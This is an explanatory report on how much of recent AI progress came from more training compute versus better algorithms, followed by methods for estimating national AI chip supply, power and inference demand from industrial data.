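*E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants.

This equation has no place for better methods, so the researchers replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" versions that grow every year:

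effective *N* = *N* × e^(*a* × years since the base year)

effective *D* = *D* × e^(*b* × years since the base year)

A model trained with 2023 methods behaves like a larger model trained on more text with the methods of an earlier base year. Training compute is proportional to model size *N* times the amount of training text *D*. If better methods increase effective *N* at a yearly rate *a* and effective *D* at a yearly rate *b*, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(*a* + *b*) each year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

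"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to compute, which had grown faster than algorithmic efficiency. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. If it grew 4.5-fold a year while efficiency grew 2.8-fold, compute's share of the improvement was 59%.

Predicting text is only loosely related to what people use models for, but tests of more useful skills stop distinguishing between the best models once they all score near 100%. A second paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), addresses this by putting models and tests on a single scale. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and the gap between the two predicts how well the model does on the test. Researchers can then compare old and new models that have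 no tests in common, as long as other models' results connect the tests each one took.

The researchers combined these scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from each source. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, and with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, compute accounts for 46% of the improvement.

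The rate of six covers a later period than the earlier estimate, and it includes anything that raises test scores without adding much training compute. One example is reinforcement learning on hard problems, which became widespread after 2023 and does little to improve how well a model predicts ordinary text.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' results imply for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models, removed well-known improvements from them, and measured how much more compute the models needed without each one. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Others in the published literature added less than another 10-fold, for a total of under 100-fold.

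To find the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs, a common design for language models before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When the researchers extrapolated this advantage to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change of design.

By this account, better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 brought gains of less than 1.5-fold a year for small models and about 2.2-fold a year for very large ones. The experiments covered only about half a dozen inventions, none from after 2023, and left out most of the work on sparse models and reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since.

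### The dispute over catching up

A much higher estimate started an argument on the forum LessWrong that ran into 2026. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models by their score on an index of capability benchmarks. For each level, it tracks the least training compute anyone had used to reach it and measures how fast that amount fell. The amount fell 16-fold per year at the median level and almost 60-fold per year in a weighted average. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

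One commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. Both had a reputation for making up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could easily match them with far less. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong.

The commenter also objected that the estimates vary widely, which is harder to answer. Yearly rates at single levels ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. With a spread this wide, the average depends heavily on which models happen to be in the data, so the exact figure is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that developers had tuned later models to the benchmarks, or that test questions had leaked into their training data. Either would make later models look more efficient than they are.

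Despite this, the two largely agreed about what would happen next. The commenter forecast that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author thought that quite likely. Both also thought 3-fold a year was too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

Much of the gap between 6-fold and 16-fold probably exists because the estimates measure different things. A company that is catching up can copy published methods and train its model to imitate a stronger one, while the leading company has no stronger model to imitate. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. At 16-fold a year, that developer could match the leader's current model in about 10 months, compared with about 15 months at 6-fold.

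| Estimate | What it holds constant | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Loss, 2012–2023 | under 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Loss, 2012–2023 | about 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Score on a combined scale | about 6-fold |
| The catch-up post | Score already reached by others | 16- to 60-fold |

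### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

All these estimates rely on outsiders' figures for at least some models. In late 2026, two leading developers published their own data. In the first release, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reported the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on.

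GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss then stayed almost flat for nearly three years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

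Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pre-training. He also reports two doubts about OpenAI's perplexity curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and its figures may not correct for this, while the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but OpenAI admits that its test data are small.

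Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes the same kind of curve for Claude. Anthropic also published scores on AECI, its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article.

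| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so OpenAI's 0.9 and Anthropic's 0.28 are not comparable. Anthropic also tested Claude with its best internal settings but tested OpenAI's models with public ones.

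The OpenAI models in the table allow a rough comparison between making a model larger and adding reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was a much larger model than GPT-4o, and it scored 10 points higher. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning, which probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and o1 scored 15.5 points higher. If so, the change that used less compute brought the larger gain. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.5 may also have had better data and o1 uses far more compute to answer each question.

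Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

The 10²⁶ figure is strong evidence that not every new frontier model needs a large increase in training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP took at most 2.6 times as much. If frontier efficiency grew 6-fold a year in the two years between them, compute accounts for at most 21% of the growth in effective compute. Some of the efficiency difference may have already existed in 2024, if Anthropic's methods were ahead of Meta's.

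But Anthropic didn't publish the training compute of each model, so nobody outside the company can calculate the split for Claude. "Most" models could include several releases built on one base, as well as small models that took little compute to train. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the Fable models and perhaps Opus 5.5 taking more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The thread also reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the number isn't low because reinforcement learning was left out.

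Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4 and its immediate successors took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he cut this to roughly a quarter after the disclosure. He halved the estimate by assuming 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000, and halved it again by assuming that Anthropic trained at 16 bits instead of 8, which halves an H100's speed. A FLOP total therefore depends on the precision of the arithmetic even when the chips and the training time stay the same, so Anthropic's critics and regulators can't fully interpret "10²⁶" without knowing the precision.

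Kaplan's conclusion also may not apply to other developers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, compute may account for more of its rivals' progress than of its own.

### Compute and methods grew together

The figures so far assume that the two factors are separate things with separate effects. Their history makes this hard to check, because both grew steadily at the same time. Suppose a capability index rises 14 points a year while training compute grows 4-fold a year. How much of the rise comes from compute depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth:

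| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points from methods | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 5 | 2.1-fold |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 6.3-fold |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | about 160-fold |

These numbers are invented, but every row fits the 14-point trend perfectly. More years of the same trend wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

The usual reply is to compare models released at the same time with different amounts of compute. This works well for models that one company trained in several sizes with the same methods, but badly across companies. If one company uses ten times as much compute as another but has weaker methods, extra compute will look less valuable than it is, and the estimate will move towards the bottom row. The commenter had this worry about Grok 3. Dropping that model barely changed the catch-up result, but the problem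 applies to any comparison across companies.

### Better methods also cost compute

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take up most of the research compute at the developers with published estimates. Part of the gain in efficiency is therefore a delayed effect of having more chips.

In the worked example, training compute grew 4-fold and efficiency 6-fold. Suppose efficiency would have grown only 3-fold if the company had not been able to run more experiments than the year before. Then compute is responsible for the 4-fold growth in training and for a further 2-fold gain in efficiency:

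compute's share = (ln 4 + ln 2) ÷ ln 24 = 65%

The share was 44% before, and nothing about the models or the chips has changed. The first figure measures how much progress came from larger training runs, and the second measures how much came from the company having more chips. This is also how Kaplan can hold both that algorithms have dominated and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

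Nobody knows what the 3 in this example should be. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the link between compute and AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so algorithms can't improve rapidly while compute stays flat. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, which people who expect AI to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would reject.

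AI agents also make it harder to separate the contribution of compute from that of algorithms. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own work on research probably explained most of the acceleration. When an agent finds a better training method, the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency in the formula, even though it came partly from spending on the chips that run the agent instead of on salaries.

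### Methods that pay only at large scale

If a method helps more at larger scale, as Gundlach found for transformers, its value depends on the compute available. Progress then can't be accurately described as the product of two separate factors, one for compute and one for algorithms.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and new methods. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so at this scale the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company uses the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so at the smaller scale the reduction is a factor of 2.5.

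Effective compute grew tenfold, and the share due to compute depends on whether the extra compute or the new methods are counted first. If the extra compute came first, it gave a factor of 3 and the new methods then gave 3.3, so compute's share is 48%. If the new methods came first, they gave 2.5 and the extra compute then gave 4, so its share is 60%. The two arrived together, and no fact about the company makes one order correct. Ho and colleagues averaged over orders like these, which here gives 54%. That is a fair convention, but a planner can't use it to predict what would happen if the compute stopped growing.

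Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving quickly without new chips. He argues that scale matters less than critics think for estimates made inside AI companies. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time, so counting the algorithmic gain before or after the compute gain gives similar answers. The difference is much larger for a study that spans a decade. In one of his invented examples, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

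His argument depends on a guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

### What belongs to neither term

Better training data is the clearest example of an improvement that is neither more training compute nor a better algorithm in the ordinary sense. A developer that pays mathematicians to write out solutions may get a stronger model from the same algorithm and the same number of FLOP. In Ho and colleagues' equation, this gain appears as an increase in effective *D*, and so as algorithmic efficiency. A rival that learned the developer's algorithms but couldn't buy its data would not get the same gain.

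Distilling a small model from a larger one can look like a huge gain in efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives an efficiency gain of about 33-fold. Counting BERT's training as well brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which is no gain. The right count depends on whether the developer would have trained the larger model anyway.

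The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models such as o1 produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the version of o1 that reasons longest scored 77%, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The formula attributes nearly all of that gain to efficiency rather than training compute, but a good part of it may come from using more compute on every question, which is a recurring expense.

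The catch-up post's reply to this point is that a shift to reasoning is algorithmic progress, just as the shift to transformers was. That is reasonable for estimating what a given training budget can achieve, but it doesn't suit an estimate of how many chips a country needs, because reasoning models need more chips to answer the same number of questions.

### The answer changes with the benchmark

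The amount of progress to explain also depends on how researchers measure capability. OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 when measured by the company's loss curve, but they gained 22 points on AECI between GPT-4o and o3 alone.

Broad measures of AI capabilities also differ on how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster after April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no acceleration in one of four capability metrics.

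Suppose compute explained 60% of AI progress before 2024 and went on adding the same amount each year. Its share would fall to 32% on a measure of progress that sped up by 90%, fall to 43% on one that sped up by 40%, and stay at 60% on one that did not speed up. All three shares could be calculated correctly from the same chips and models.

Loss doesn't run out of hard questions, and the scaling equations use it directly. But in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say companies could game it if they agreed to limits on it, and Pachocki himself acknowledges that it is hard to compare between developers and doesn't measure anything done after pre-training. A benchmark index is better for measuring usefulness, but its points have no natural size, so going from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller step than going from 170 to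 180.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A developer could measure how much of its own models' progress came from compute by training with both its old and new methods, each on the old and new amounts of compute. It has already released the models from two of these four runs, old methods with old compute and new methods with new compute. In Davidson's example, the other two would cost about $18 million for the new methods on 10²⁵ FLOP and about $55 million for the old methods on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at $2.30 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation.

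Companies can avoid the larger bill by training a series of smaller models and extrapolating. This is cheap, and they probably do it already. But extrapolating from small runs can miss methods that help only at large scale, so a check near full size is worth the money at least occasionally.

The same design works for data. If the company trains the old algorithm on the new data and the new algorithm on the old data, it can tell how much of its "algorithmic" gain came from data it bought from suppliers. For distilled models, it would report the gain both with and without the teacher model's compute.

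It is harder to test how much researchers need experiments to find better methods, because the company would have to limit some researchers' compute. It could give comparable teams different compute budgets for several months and see which found more improvements, but it would lose some research, and the teams could learn from each other's results. A slowdown in compute growth would provide a less controlled test. If efficiency kept growing at its old pace for a few years after the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption would look wrong.

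Outsiders could improve their estimates with much less than this. Pachocki and Kaplan have already published their models' loss, which AI companies used to treat as one of their most sensitive secrets. If they also published each model's training FLOP, the precision of the arithmetic, and whether that total includes training the base model, analysts could at least stop guessing how much compute the training used.

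## Estimating present and future compute needs from industrial data

A government can use industrial data to estimate whether its country will have enough AI compute. It can estimate future supply from figures on chip factories, construction and power, and future demand from figures on workers, customers and what they do with AI. If demand exceeds supply, prices rise and some users go without, while excess supply leaves chips idle.

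### From wafers to chips

An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two. The industry can make only as many chips as the scarcest of these allows. If it could make enough processors for 30 million chips in a year, packaging for 15 million and memory for 12 million, it would produce 12 million chips, and doubling processor output would not add any. Making 25% more memory would add 3 million chips, and packaging would then become the limit.

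In 2025 the main limits on AI chip production were packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Most of the rest of the wafers went into phones, PCs and other products. A chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but getting more memory meant waiting for new production lines.

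According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became scarcer, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out. Processor wafers may be the next limit, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process and AI will take a larger share of the capacity for that process.

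To turn memory output into a number of chips, a forecaster also has to know the chips' designs. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 has 141, so the same amount of memory is enough for about half as many B300s as H200s. But each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so those B300s would have about 22% more computing power than the H200s.

Forecasts for the next few months can be fairly accurate because chips take months to make. TSMC starts fabricating a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so chips due to ship at the end of March 2027 entered production in early December 2026. For later dates, forecasters have to rely on suppliers' expansion plans.

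### AI 2027's forecast

In April 2025, AI 2027's compute forecast used such plans to project the world's AI compute to the end of 2027. It multiplied two yearly growth rates:

growth in compute produced = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

The forecast rounds this to 2.25. Efficiency here means computing speed per unit of chip area. The 1.35 continues a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected the Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the area, which is a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

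Dean derived the 1.65 from expected growth in packaging and memory capacity. TSMC planned to expand packaging about 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand for memory. Dean expected both industries to grow faster than this and double their capacity every year. He then divided this twofold growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives about 1.65.

| Year | Chips produced (in H100-sized units of area) | Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | H100e produced | Total H100e at year end |
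|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

Packaging capacity grew faster than TSMC had planned. According to Epoch AI, it rose about 1.9-fold, from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. This is close to the growth Dean assumed.

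### How the forecast has done

The forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was about 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million, which would make the forecast slightly too high. The report's growth rate matches one that Epoch AI published in January 2026, so its total probably also comes from Epoch AI's early data, which left out part of the last quarter's sales.

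The forecast was less accurate about growth than about the total.

| | AI 2027's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Total in mid-2026 | 27 million | 31 to 33 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million | close to 50 million, at the recent pace |

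The forecast overestimated the starting number of chips and underestimated how many would be added, so its errors partly cancelled out. It predicted that the total would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but the total roughly tripled. The true starting figure may be somewhat higher than 6.9 million, though, because Epoch AI has no data from before 2022, and none from before 2024 for several chip makers.

The most recent totals in the table come from Epoch AI's growth rates, and the forecast's mid-2026 figure is based on steady growth between its year-end figures. At the recent pace, the world's total passed 40 million around the end of September 2026, three months ahead of the forecast.

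Dean described his totals as "available" compute, but they include every chip produced. If chips take three months to become operational, only 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025, and the forecast was about 12% too high. A forecast can overestimate the chips in use even when it underestimates the chips sold.

AI 2027 also projected that the leading developer, which it based on OpenAI, would have 1.6 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 9% of the world's compute, and would spend $16 billion on compute that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e, and the company reportedly spent $16.3 billion. For 2026, AI 2027 forecast $40 billion in compute spending, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion.

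The forecast was less accurate about how the company would use its compute. The forecast was that 30% would go to serving customers in 2025, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent about as much on inference as on research and development.

The forecast was that China would hold a steady share of about 12% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. 72% is located in the United States, about seven times China's share.

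### Why Epoch AI gives two growth rates

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gave a rate of 2.5-fold a year for new capacity since 2024. Epoch AI calculated the earlier figure by fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter, so both figures measure growth in sales rather than in the total capacity of all existing chips. They differ mainly because they cover different years.

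| Quarter | H100e sold | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Last quarter of 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9-fold |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 1.9 million | 3.6-fold |
| Last quarter of 2025 | about 4 million | 2.1-fold |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums from Epoch AI's January table, and the last figure is its later estimate. Starting the trend in 2024, instead of fitting it to the whole period, leaves out most of the surge of 2023, when customers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

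Growth in the total stock of chips slowed later than growth in sales. The stock grew about 4.4-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too, because recent chips will make up nearly all of it.

Projections depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose the stock reaches 49 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 10 million sold in the last quarter. If quarterly sales stayed at that level, the total would be 89 million at the end of 2027. It would be about 122 million if sales grew 2.5-fold per year, and 138 million if they grew 3.3-fold. AI 2027's forecast of 100 million is towards the lower end of this range.

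It isn't clear whether sales growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Dean expected a slowdown after 2027, when a shortage of processor wafers would cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With efficiency still growing 1.35-fold a year, compute production would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

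### From chips to working data centres

New chips can't be used until there is a data centre to house them and a power supply to run them. AI 2027 assumed that data centres would need an average of 700 watts per H100e in 2026. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a site needs twice the rated power of its chips, gives about 1,120 watts per H100e for a GB300 and 1,400 for an H100. By that rule, the 40 million H100e that AI 2027 projected for the end of 2026 would need 45 to 56 gigawatts, well above its own estimate of 29. AI 2027's forecast was too low for chips and may have been even further off for power.

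If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027, chip makers will add about 73 million H100e. These would need 82 gigawatts at 1,120 watts each, or 40 gigawatts if Rubin chips bring the average down to the 550 watts that AI 2027 assumed for that year. Amazon's site in Indiana, one of the largest in the world, has about 1.1 gigawatts, so the industry would have to build 37 to 75 sites of that size in a year. If builders managed only 30 gigawatts at 1,120 watts per H100e, they could install 27 million H100e, and the other 46 million would be delayed.

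Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year. But the record reflects only the fastest builder, and most projects take longer.

*The Compute Coalition* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates the cost of delays in opening a data centre. Its financial model includes construction and equipment costs, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time it takes to open. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, so a company should be willing to pay at least twice the usual American price for power if that lets it open a year earlier.

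The model ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive countries for data centres, mainly because large projects open fastest there. Germany ranks last. These rankings depend heavily on construction times. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and India could rise from fifth to second by building a year faster. Planners who use the model to predict where new compute will go therefore also need to predict how long permits and grid connections will take.

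Supply also depends on finance. Winter-Levy and colleagues put spending by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate. Higher interest rates could then slow construction even if chips were plentiful.

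### How much compute users need

The need for inference can be estimated from the number of users and how much each one uses:

H100e needed = (users × tokens per user per day × FLOP per token) ÷ (86,400 × peak speed of an H100 × utilisation)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. Suppose a country has 10 million workers who each use 200,000 tokens a day, counting both what they send to a model and what it writes. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 200 billion FLOP, and the chips run at 30% utilisation:

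(10⁷ × 200,000 × 2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (86,400 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.3) = about 7,800 H100e

This is a small fleet, which would need about 9 megawatts at 1,120 watts per H100e. But the result is an average over the whole day and depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | H100e needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7,800 |
| Utilisation of 10% | 23,400 |
| All use falls within eight hours of the day | 23,400 |
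| Both of the above | 70,200 |
| Each worker's agents make 100 requests a day, with no reuse of earlier results | 555,000 |
| The same agents, with 95% of the input reused | 29,400 |

A country that builds only enough compute for average demand would turn users away during working hours. If it builds enough for peak demand, most of its chips will be idle at night unless it runs other work on them, such as training or requests that can wait.

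The rows for agents use the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis collected, in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. A worker's allowance of 200,000 tokens would cover only one such request. At 100 requests a day, each worker would use about 14 million tokens. If the system can reuse stored results for 95% of the input, the number of new tokens to process falls by a factor of 19. Both the 95% and the 100 requests are invented, but the range shows why a forecast in tokens means little unless we know how many of them are new.

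The H100e figures leave out the memory needed to store those results, so a fleet of old H100s would support far fewer agents than the table suggests.

For a billion workers worldwide, the original assumptions would give 780,000 H100e, or about 2% of the world's compute in mid-2026. With agents and no reuse, the estimate would be 55 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold so far.

AI 2027 used the same reasoning in reverse to check its estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It assumed that the company used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers, at 10% utilisation, and calculated that these could process about 2 trillion tokens a day. It then compared this with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024, that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. To get from Altman's figure to 2 trillion tokens, AI 2027 had to assume a rate of growth in usage during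 the year and that customers sent as much text as they received. The two figures agree, but the comparison relies on so many assumptions that it only weakly supports the estimate of 75,000 H100s.

A country that wants to train its own models needs extra compute. In the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 100,000 H100s 33 days at 35% utilisation. Finishing the same run in 90 days would take about 37,000 H100s, almost five times the average fleet for the country's 10 million workers. The run would also need its chips in one well-connected cluster, while the workers could use chips spread over many sites.

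### Estimating needs by sector

A national estimate can repeat this calculation for each sector and add up the results. The next example uses invented figures for workers and tokens, and the same model and utilisation as before.

| Sector | Workers | Tokens per worker per day | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 300,000 | 10 million | 11,700 |
| Health care | 1 million | 100,000 | 390 |
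| Call centres | 200,000 | 500,000 | 390 |
| Other office work | 4 million | 100,000 | 1,560 |
| Total | 5.5 million | | 14,040 |

Software developers make up about 5% of these workers but need 83% of the compute. If they actually use twice as much compute as the planner estimated, the true total would be 83% higher. Doubling the number of health workers who use AI would add less than 3% to the total.

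Surveys of adoption usually count users, so they can miss most of what determines the need for compute. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. This suggests that many more mathematicians were using AI, or at least acknowledging it, but it doesn't show how many tokens each one used. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year. But even a few months of such growth in one sector could make a national forecast useless.

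Governments have rarely had this kind of data. In 2023 the OECD found that no country had a targeted plan for its AI compute, and it listed the compute demands of AI systems among the things policymakers needed to understand better. In its blueprint, the OECD asks governments to consider the availability and use of compute, and to match both to the goals of their AI strategies. A government that wants AI in hospitals, for example, would work out how many clinicians would use it and for what before deciding how many chips to buy.

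The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have also begun to open public computing resources to academics and start-ups. Applications for time on these machines could show how much compute researchers want. But if access is free, applicants have little reason to ask for only what they need.

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* compares 67 countries using data on servers, planned data centres, skills and energy. It also includes forecasts of server spending, which come closer to measuring future demand but can change quickly. For example, the forecast for yearly growth in the United Arab Emirates' server revenue fell from 29% in the 2023 edition to 17% in the 2024 edition. Over five years, 29% growth would multiply revenue by 3.6, compared with 2.2 for 17% growth.

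The institute also counted 5,796 megawatts of data centres that companies had announced they would build in the United States over the following three years. At 1,120 watts per H100e, these would hold about 5.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's data imply that the world added roughly 25 million H100e between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. If 72% went to the United States, the country received about 18 million in half the time. Some of these chips went into existing buildings, and some were probably not yet in use. But the list of announced projects clearly left out much of what companies were about to build.

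Spending plans can have the opposite problem. AI 2027 used xAI's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers to estimate that the company would gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025, bringing its total to about 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the company, now SpaceXAI, was using 640,000 at the end of that year, and that SpaceX had 1.4 million only by mid-2026. The announcement was a fair guide to how much compute the company would eventually have, but the forecast was about six months too early.

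### Why spending is not the same as need

Spending rises when prices rise, even if buyers get no more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four large chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that $20 billion bought more memory, because newer chips have more of it. But in a shortage, suppliers can also charge more for each gigabyte, and the spending total doesn't show how much of the increase came from higher prices.

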